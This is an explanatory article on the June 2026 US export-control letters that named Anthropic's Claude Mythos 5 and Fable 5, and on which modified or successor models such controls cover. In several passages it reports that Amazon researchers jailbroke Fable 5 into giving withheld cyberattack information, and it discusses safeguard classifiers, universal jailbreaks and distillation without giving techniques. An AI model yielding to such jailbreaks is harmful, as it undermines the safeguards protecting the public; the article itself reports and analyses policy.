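# Export controls that name specific AI models, and what happens when a successor appears

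## How can an export control apply to an AI model?

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and know-how may leave the country and who may have them. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes how several US departments share the work. The State Department handles weapons, the Treasury handles sanctions, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that also have military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the department's rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and issues the licences under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

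These rules used to apply to AI almost entirely through chips. In June 2026, Commerce applied them to two models by name, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both from the American developer Anthropic, and required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either. The scope of such an order depends partly on what the EAR control in general and partly on what an AI model is.

### Items, transactions, recipients and licences

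An export control has four working parts: an item, a transaction, a destination or recipient, and a licence.

The 2018 Act, now codified in the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, defines an item as a commodity, software or technology. "Technology" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, and includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. For example, a turbine is a commodity, and the drawings a factory could use to build one are technology.

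If a firm in Texas ships a server to a buyer in Munich, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Mumbai, that is a reexport, and American law still applies. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Munich, that is an in-country transfer, a term that covers any change of end use or end user within one foreign country. The same server might need a licence, meaning permission from BIS, for one country or customer but not for another. The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter skip the application if the transaction meets stated conditions.

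Not every American export needs a licence. The EAR cover everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is. But according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item being "subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it. It needs a licence only if another provision requires one. Most published information and software fall outside the EAR, which matters for AI because some developers post their models for anyone to download.

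The Act's policy statement allows the government to impose controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary to protect national security or further foreign policy.

### The control list and the letter

Every entry on the US Commerce Control List has a classification number that shows which of ten categories and five groups it belongs to. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created entry 4E091 for AI models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The GAO, the auditing office of Congress, describes the entry as a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work.

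Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule containing that entry. On 13 May, according to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Some commentators call the rule rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, more cautiously describes a policy of non-enforcement.

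The EAR often describe things by measurable properties. BIS's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, for example, classifies a NAND flash memory chip as "advanced-node" if it has 128 layers or more. The definition applies regardless of the chip's maker or name, and BIS doesn't have to amend it when a new chip comes out.

End-use and end-user controls start from the recipient and what the recipient will do. They can catch an item that appears nowhere on the list. The provision that Commerce cited in June 2026, section 744.22, is a good specimen. Its first paragraph, in the text from BIS, forbids anyone to export any item subject to the EAR without a licence if they know it is meant for military-intelligence use in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela or a few other countries such as Iran. ("Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability.)

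A prohibition that depends on what the exporter knows does not cover risks that only the government knows about. The next paragraph of the section therefore lets BIS tell people that they need a licence because it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with such a user. BIS can do this publicly, through the Federal Register, or "individually by specific notice". An individual notice is known in the trade as an "is informed" letter.

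BIS sends the letter confidentially to one company, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. It takes effect at once, with no public rulemaking, and can cover items that needed no licence the day before. BIS sometimes sends letters before it issues a formal rule. Chip companies, for example, received them in 2022 before the rule of 7 October that year restricted chip exports to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that no other agency had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that the law required no such review, S&P Global (2026) reported. If a company applies for a licence under section 744.22, BIS reviews the application with a presumption of denial.

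A letter is quick to issue, but it applies only to the company that receives it and the transactions it describes. The regulation does not specify how BIS must identify the item, so a letter could in principle cover a whole class of models defined by what they can do. The June 2026 letter instead named two products, requiring a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model".

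### Exports that never leave California

The EAR also apply to some exchanges between people in the same building, if one of them is a "foreign person". A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual such as a refugee. The term also covers foreign governments, and companies and other bodies not organised under US law. Someone on a work visa is a foreign person, however long they have lived in the US.

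A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or source code by inspecting something that reveals it or from a spoken or written explanation. If this happens inside the United States, the EAR treat it as an export, called a deemed export, to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

When a chip company in San Jose shows and explains a controlled design file to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, it exports technology to India, even though the file stays in California. If that technology needs a licence for India, the company must get one before showing her the file. The same requirement applies to sending her the password to the encrypted file, if the company knows the password will let her read it. If she had a green card, showing her the file would not be an export.

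The deemed-export rule has a limit that matters for AI. It covers learning how a thing works or how to make it, but not merely operating it. The University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* tells staff that a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, though receiving the technology or source code behind it may require one. But SLAC's *Deemed Export*, written for a national laboratory in California, counts hands-on training as a release when it conveys controlled know-how about using the equipment. For software, the definition of a deemed export includes source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

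If the same engineer moves to an AI company, the rules turn on what exactly she can see there.

### What a model consists of

The core of a model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the system produces useful output. The weights and the architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine, together make up the whole working model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. They are stored as a file that someone can copy, carry abroad or steal, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer.

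A model rarely has just one file of weights. Training a large model can take months, and the developer saves the weights at intervals, partly to avoid losing the whole run in a crash. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it exists well before the release has a name.

Someone who has a model's weights can also train it further after release. This is called fine-tuning, and it usually uses a much smaller and more specialised set of examples to make the model better at some task or change how it behaves. The result is a new set of weights derived almost entirely from the old one.

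Distillation is a way to copy a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. A group sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model may do many of the same things as the original, even if it has a different architecture and shares none of the original's weights. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill its Claude models.

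Most customers never handle a model's weights file. They have hosted access, which means they send a prompt over a network to the provider's servers, where the model runs, and receive an answer. The weights stay on those servers. Lawyers dispute whether an answer sent to a foreign person is an export at all.

The provider of a hosted model puts safeguards around it. Some are trained into the model's weights, and others are separate programs. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes classifiers, which are AI systems that check for misuse and stop the main model from answering. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or what looks like an attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead of Fable 5. A provider can tighten, loosen or remove such classifiers without changing the main model's weights.

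The last component is the product name, and it's the one the June letter used.

### One set of weights, two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered it to the general public as Fable 5, with the full set of classifiers. It offered the model at the same price as Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos in those sessions. The two names therefore distinguish two sets of safeguards and two groups of customers, and someone who stole the weights of either would have the same model.

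Even Anthropic used the names inconsistently. It planned a third arrangement, for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off. One passage of the announcement describes this as access to Fable 5 with those safeguards removed, while another lists the same researchers among the future users of Mythos 5. The inconsistency doesn't appear to be evasive. A product name is a commercial label, and a company doesn't have to resolve this kind of ambiguity until a legal duty depends on the name.

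One name can also cover a model that changes. Anthropic said at launch that it would keep refining Fable 5's safeguards, so a month later Fable 5 could refuse different requests than it did at first. The weights could change too. Software developers call the model by the identifier "claude-fable-5". If Anthropic fine-tuned the model to resist a new way of getting around its safeguards and put the new weights behind the same identifier, customers calling "claude-fable-5" would get a model with different weights from the one they had used the week before.

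A control that names a model leaves unclear which models the name covers, since a developer can rename, retrain or replace a set of weights. It is also unclear whether the control applies to a file or to its use. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the act of inference (running the model to get an answer) or the capability itself. If the export is the weights, the rule affects the few people who can access the file, including some of Anthropic's engineers, and ordinary customers can carry on as before. If it is use, every prompt from a foreign person counts as an export.

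## What did the June 2026 order cover, and how did it end?

The licence requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, imposed it in a letter to Anthropic on 12 June 2026, relaxed it in a second letter on 26 June and withdrew it in a third on 30 June. Customers' access never quite matched the letters' terms, partly because Anthropic cut off more people than the first letter required.

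| Date in 2026 | Licence requirement | Access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Fable 5 open to the public, Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| 12 June | Both models | No customers for either model |
| 26 June | Fable 5 as before; Mythos 5 with exemptions for listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's | Mythos 5 returns to the listed organisations; still no Fable 5 |
| 30 June | None | Fable 5 returns worldwide from 1 July; Mythos 5 stays with approved US organisations |

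### The week of the launch

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April, with a limited group of companies and institutions. It warned that the model was too good at finding software security holes to release more widely (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing of AI models.

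A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

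On Thursday, Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information it was supposed to withhold. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, draws this account from several news reports and adds that it's unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the White House asked. Officials then had several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June.

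### What the first letter required

Bloomberg published the letter four days later. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, contains the sentence that imposes the requirement. "Until further notice", Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". BIS grants this type of licence on a particular application, unlike a general permission, which any exporter can rely on.

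The requirement also applied to deemed exports, so Anthropic needed a licence before releasing either model to its own foreign staff in the United States, according to the most detailed summary of the letter, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* by Cyber Security News. No country was exempt from the licence requirement.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, covers military intelligence. According to Dawn, he wrote that officials saw a risk of the models reaching military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But Harvard Law Review notes that he didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, authorises interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters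 that Commerce had never used that power before.

Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied to the whole world. Diversion could partly explain this, since a customer in a friendly country can pass an item on to an unfriendly one. Even so, Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic failed to comply. To get a licence, the company had to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter. The licence requirement would stand until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it.

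The published quotations from the letter and the summaries by journalists and lawyers don't mention later versions, fine-tuned copies, distilled models or successors. The wording is slightly ambiguous. Lutnick gave the two models their full names in one place, including the number 5, but in the sentence that imposes the requirement he wrote only "the Mythos or Fable models". Taken alone, that phrase could include the Mythos model from April or a future Mythos 6. It's more natural to read it as shorthand for the two models he had already named, and Anthropic read it that way. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, told customers that access to all the company's other models would continue.

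### Why nobody could use the models

The letter didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans at home. A US citizen in Ohio could have gone on using Fable 5 without anyone needing a licence, and so could a green-card holder next door. (Anthropic and much of the press wrote that the order covered "foreign nationals", which would include the green-card holder. The EAR's term "foreign person" doesn't.)

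The order took effect immediately, but Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Suppose fifty engineers at a Chicago bank use a company account, and one of them is in the country on a work visa. If using the model counts as receiving an export, she needs a licence to use Fable 5, but Anthropic could not tell from the account or its location that she was the one typing. The company had hundreds of millions of users to sort on a Friday evening, under threat of criminal penalties, so it disabled both models for everyone.

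Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests in passing that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, since a worldwide outage drew much more attention than a partial one would have, but the practical reasons seem enough to explain the shutdown.

Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest of Anthropic's range stayed available throughout, so customers who lost the newest model fell back on older ones. The loss was worse for anyone who had wanted to use Mythos for defence. Anthropic had offered the European Union access in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

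### Two accounts of the trigger

An unnamed official gave the administration's first explanation in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. The official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model would have to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

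Over the weekend David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave a different account of what had to happen next, writing that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found it, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the administration reluctantly imposed the control. Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate, and one told Fox Business that its "recklessness" was to blame, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

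Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding and the fairness of the process. It wrote in a 12 June statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a small number of minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

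On 30 June Anthropic published the results of its own tests. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic lists could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are Anthropic's own, and the company stood to benefit from this result. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also says that, by all accounts, the capabilities in the Amazon report were not cutting-edge. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

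Anthropic is probably right about what the jailbreak produced, but officials may still have had reason to worry, because they were also thinking about future jailbreaks. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. By 30 June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though Anthropic thought someone would probably find one eventually. While a universal jailbreak of Haiku 4.5 would give an attacker only a weak model, one of Fable 5 would give them roughly the capabilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. According to CyberScoop, the Amazon report convinced officials that jailbreaks of this more serious kind were close.

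Anthropic answered that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and argued that if a narrow one justified a recall, nobody could release a new frontier model. According to Axios, as cited by Nolan, an administration official replied that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because they didn't exceed Mythos's level of capability, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government before release. That threshold would apply to any developer, but Lutnick's letter is not reported to have contained one, only the names of two products from one company.

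In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down and the company declined. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. The two accounts differ over how much time and evidence Anthropic had when it declined, and nobody has published a record of the calls that would settle this.

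Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Members of Congress asked Kessler, the head of BIS, what had triggered the order at his July hearing. According to S&P Global, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. His answer fits slightly awkwardly with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may still have judged the remaining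 risk too high, since a very dangerous model can be risky even with strong safeguards.

### The partial exemption of 26 June

Talks began at once, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The two sides spoke almost daily after that. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. The questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), included what criteria he would use to rescind the requirement, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, and whether other developers should expect similar letters. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

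Lutnick sent his second letter on the afternoon of 26 June. He addressed it to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had met him during the talks while Amodei kept a lower profile. Lutnick called the two models the "Covered Models" and wrote that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5.

The exemption, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in the attached Annex A, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees. Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The June 12 requirement still applied to everyone else.

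Lutnick changed nothing about Fable 5, even though it is the version with more safeguards. This makes more sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. Commerce could review a list of a hundred organisations and decide that it trusted each of them, which it could never do with the general public.

The result was odder for Anthropic's own engineers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same underlying model. Read literally, the letter allowed a Canadian engineer at Anthropic to work with that model as Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while Anthropic still needed a licence to give her Fable 5, the safer version. It's hard to believe that anyone intended this, but such results follow when the legal categories are product names and the products overlap almost completely.

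Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", and to "adjust the scope of license requirements on the Covered Models" if circumstances changed. As quoted, the second power concerns the requirements on models that the order already covered, and doesn't mention adding new ones. This hardly limited him in practice, since the first letter had shown how quickly he could write another.

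On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of government-approved partners. It did so at the administration's request, and no report mentions a licence requirement.

### The terms of the withdrawal

The third letter, dated 30 June and again addressed to Brown, ended the requirement for both models. Lutnick posted the key passage on X, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes it: after BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn".

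The word "now" presumably refers to the new classifier Anthropic had trained in the meantime to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases. It also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests, and some routine coding and debugging work goes to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic described no change to the main model. The government lifted its control on the two named models after the company changed a filter around one of them.

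Lutnick also relied on commitments from Anthropic. Spencer Fane lists three in the letter: to proactively detect and address security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols and standards for "current and future model releases". *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) summarises the letter the same way, so the commitments do appear to extend to future models. That is broader than the commitment Lutnick had credited to Anthropic four days earlier, which was to work on protocols, standards and releases for the "Covered Models" only.

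Anthropic's own announcement is more specific about new models. If one "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in an area relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to it and its safeguards. The partners can then run their own tests before broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them. The company also promised to quickly share information about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

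The licence requirement applied only to two models, while the promises apply to models that didn't yet exist. The promises are weaker, though, because they provide early access for testing rather than a right to forbid a release, and Anthropic makes the initial decision about whether a new model advances the frontier enough to qualify. According to Spencer Fane, the specific terms remain undisclosed.

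The force of Anthropic's commitments comes mostly from the letter's final paragraph. In it, Commerce reserved the right to reconsider, and to reimpose a licence requirement, "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Lutnick gave no criteria for either condition and offered the company no notice, hearing or appeal. The published wording also does not specify which models a reimposed requirement would cover. If Anthropic broke a promise about a future model, a new requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would not address the breach, and Commerce would presumably name the new model in another letter.

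Fable 5 came back on 1 July for users around the world, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 more slowly. After the order was withdrawn, it no longer needed a licence to give the model to anyone, but by 30 June it had restored access only for the US organisations approved on 26 June. It was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones.

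At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

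## Does a control that names a model cover later versions and modified copies?

A control that names a model covers some later versions and modified copies, but not all. Lutnick's letter of 12 June almost certainly covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5 even if they were renamed or given different safeguards, and it probably covered lightly altered copies of them. It didn't cover a new model that shared none of their weights, however capable. Whether it covered checkpoints and more heavily modified copies depends on what counts as a "model".

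The published quotations from the letter contain no definition, and the EAR don't supply one. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" alongside blueprints and formulae, but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, so its drafters weren't thinking of anything like Claude. The firm adds that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

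"Claude Mythos 5 Model" could mean the product that Anthropic sold under that name, the weights behind it, or the skill at finding and exploiting software flaws that worried officials. Mayer Brown mentions a narrow reading of the letter similar to the last of these, in which BIS was trying to address the models' offensive output and not to claim authority over AI models generally.

Lutnick named both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although they share one set of weights. This seems to favour the product reading, since one name would have been enough to cover the weights, but drafters often list aliases to be safe. BIS's Entity List, which names foreign companies subject to special licence requirements, gives several aliases for many of them without implying that each is a separate company. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June treated the two Claude names as aliases, and their letter,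 published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, refers to "a single AI model".

Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser quoted by Gizmodo, called the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". His complaint is about hosted access, but it's also a reason not to assume that every word in the letter was chosen deliberately.

### The same weights with a new name or new safeguards

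Suppose that on 13 June Anthropic had put the Mythos 5 weights behind a new identifier, called the result Claude Sonata, and offered it to a bank in London. Anthropic's lawyers could have argued that the letter didn't cover Sonata, because it identifies what it covers only by name and doesn't name Sonata. They could have added that Lutnick had thought it necessary to give two names for one set of weights.

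The letter would have covered Sonata despite the new label. According to Cyber Security News's summary, the letter applied to sending or taking the model out of the United States in any manner, and relabelling a model doesn't change what leaves the country. Similarly, a company that repaints a controlled machine tool still needs a licence to ship it.

It is harder to say whether a control still covers a model when its safeguards change. Anthropic says the two named models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, differ only in their safeguards, and after 26 June Lutnick's rules for them also differed. The same model with a third set of safeguards could therefore, in principle, count as one that Lutnick never named.

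Anthropic and Lutnick both seem to have treated safeguards as separate from the model, so that safeguards could make an export acceptable without changing what the item was. During the talks, Anthropic trained a better classifier for Fable 5. It could have declared the improved version a different model that the order didn't cover, but it kept Fable 5 offline until Lutnick withdrew the requirement. When he relaxed the order on 26 June, he gave "appropriate safeguards" as a reason to permit access to a model he still called by the same name, according to Semafor.

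Any third arrangement would also resemble the two Lutnick had already named. It is hard to argue that Anthropic's planned version for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off, falls under neither name. Until 26 June, it wouldn't have mattered which name applied. After that, a listed hospital could have had the model if it counted as Mythos 5 but not if it counted as Fable 5.

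The fallback to Opus 4.8 raises the smaller question of whether "Fable 5" means the product or the weights. When a classifier stops Fable 5 from answering a question about a virus, for example, the user gets an answer from Opus 4.8, which the order never covered. If "Fable 5" means the product, that answer came from a controlled item, though the user could have got it legally by asking Opus 4.8 directly. If it means the weights, the controlled model never answered the question. Nobody had to settle this because Anthropic turned the whole product off. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, sensibly told customers to look for every internal tool that called either model and not to assume the order affected only endpoints (the addresses that software calls) with "Mythos" in the name.

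### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

A developer can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation) or by deleting weights that contribute little (pruning). Quantisation changes most weights slightly, but few users notice if the developer does it well. Providers often serve quantised copies under the original name to save money.

Lutnick could have mentioned modified copies in his letter but didn't, which is an argument against covering any of them. A company should be able to tell from the letter what it may not export. Lutnick also threatened criminal penalties, and American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in criminal rules in favour of the accused.

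This works poorly for a compressed copy, which is still Mythos 5 for any purpose a buyer, an engineer or a spy would have. It's also weak for light fine-tuning. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on a few thousand polite customer-service conversations in French, the copy would be more polite but would still find and exploit flaws about as well as before, and almost all its abilities would come from the named weights.

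But a long fine-tuning run meant to remove Mythos 5's knowledge of hacking could leave a useful assistant that is no better at cyberattacks than an older public model. This assistant would be a copy of Mythos 5 by origin but not by capability, and Anthropic would surely sell it under another name. The letter doesn't specify how much training turns one model into another, and I doubt that a closer reading would settle the question. A lawyer could reasonably advise that this copy needs no licence, while a BIS official could reasonably require one.

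### Mythos Preview and other checkpoints

Only one real case tested which models the names covered. Anthropic had given members of Project Glasswing an earlier model called Mythos Preview, and some of them kept access after 12 June. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order*, a summary of a Bloomberg report, describes Glasswing as roughly 200 organisations and says banks and technology firms were still using the preview to look for vulnerabilities. Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, but Cisco and the chief technology officer of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, confirmed this on the record.

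Anthropic declined to explain this to Bloomberg, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. Anthropic most likely thought the order didn't apply to the preview. The type of customer can't explain the difference, because Mythos 5 had also gone only to a small group of vetted organisations, and Anthropic turned it off for all of them. Foreign staff can't explain it either, because a company like Cisco has them whichever model it uses.

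No report mentions an objection from Commerce. That is only modest evidence that officials agreed with Anthropic's reading, since they may have been glad to let defenders keep working. But Lutnick's operative sentence, as News Times quotes it, referred to "the Mythos or Fable models" with no version number. If he had meant to include every Mythos model, the preview was the obvious one to enforce the control against.

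ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had an invitation to join Glasswing but then learned that it wouldn't get access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. This fits less well with the preview being outside the order, since Anthropic could then have offered ENISA the preview. Perhaps the invitation was for Mythos 5, or perhaps Anthropic didn't want to send any Mythos model to a new foreign customer that month. The reports don't give the reason.

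They also don't explain whether Anthropic made Mythos 5 by training the preview's weights further or by starting again. So the episode shows how the parties treated an older model with its own name, but not necessarily how they would treat any earlier checkpoint. The last checkpoint that Anthropic saved before it finished Mythos 5 has no public name and may be almost as capable. An engineer who flew to Toronto with that checkpoint on a drive would have taken essentially the same technology out of the country, and would have a weak defence in arguing that it lacked the final few hours of training.

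Whether the control covers a later checkpoint depends largely on what Anthropic calls it. If the company puts the new weights behind the existing "claude-fable-5" identifier, the name in the letter still fits them. If it calls the same weights Mythos 5.1, it can reasonably argue that they are a different model. But later checkpoints and fine-tuned copies are both made by training existing weights further, so it would be strange to cover one and not the other. The better test is again how much the training changed the model.

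### Models that share no weights with the named one

A distilled model is trained on the named model's answers. Commerce's best argument for covering it would be that the named model's capability has been transferred to the distilled model, which the control was supposed to prevent. Anthropic treats distillation as a serious way to copy a model. At launch, Fable 5 notified users whenever their request was downgraded to Opus 4.8, except in cases of suspected distillation, according to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

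But the distilled model has its own weights and perhaps a different architecture, and the letter controls "the model", not its outputs. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that Lutnick's directive didn't refer to individual outputs. The essay also compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR's deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The comparison concerns whether access to a model counts as a release, but it also suggests that the EAR don't usually control a thing merely because someone could use it to reconstruct a controlled one.

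If a foreign laboratory did the distilling, Lutnick's letter might have stopped Anthropic from answering the laboratory's questions, but it wouldn't have covered the model that the laboratory built from the answers. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, and his letter put no duty on anyone else. The EAR do cover some foreign-made products that come directly from American technology, but only under rules that specify which technology counts, and naming a model in a private letter doesn't add it to those rules.

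It is even harder to read the letter as covering a model that Anthropic trains from scratch. The only textual argument for covering it is that the letter gives no version number. That argument leads to absurd results, because it would require a licence for a small, harmless model called Mythos Mini but not for a far more dangerous one called Claude Opus 6. The House members apparently didn't think the letter extended to new models from other companies, since they asked Lutnick whether he intended to send "equivalent" letters to other developers.

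| Case | Best argument that the letter covers it | Best argument that it doesn't | Stronger view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new name | A label doesn't change the item | The letter identifies models only by name | Covered |
| Same weights, different safeguards | Anthropic improved Fable 5's classifier and still waited for a new letter | Only safeguards separate the two named models | Covered |
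| Fine-tuned or compressed copy | Nearly all its ability comes from the named weights | The letter doesn't mention copies | Covered if the change is small, uncertain if it is large |
| Earlier checkpoint | "Mythos or Fable models" has no version number | Some organisations kept Mythos Preview | Not covered if it is an older model with its own name; probably covered if it is a nearly finished Mythos 5 |
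| Later checkpoint | It is the named model with more training | It may have a new version number and new abilities | Covered under the old name; otherwise depends on how much changed |
| Model distilled from outputs | The capability has been copied | It has new weights, and often a different developer | Not covered |
| New model trained from scratch | The name might include "Mythos" | It is a different item in every technical sense | Not covered |

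### How the EAR treat new versions of ordinary software

BIS rarely has this trouble with ordinary software, because the control list describes what a product does. For example, the list covers many products that use symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts the data, if that key is longer than 56 bits.

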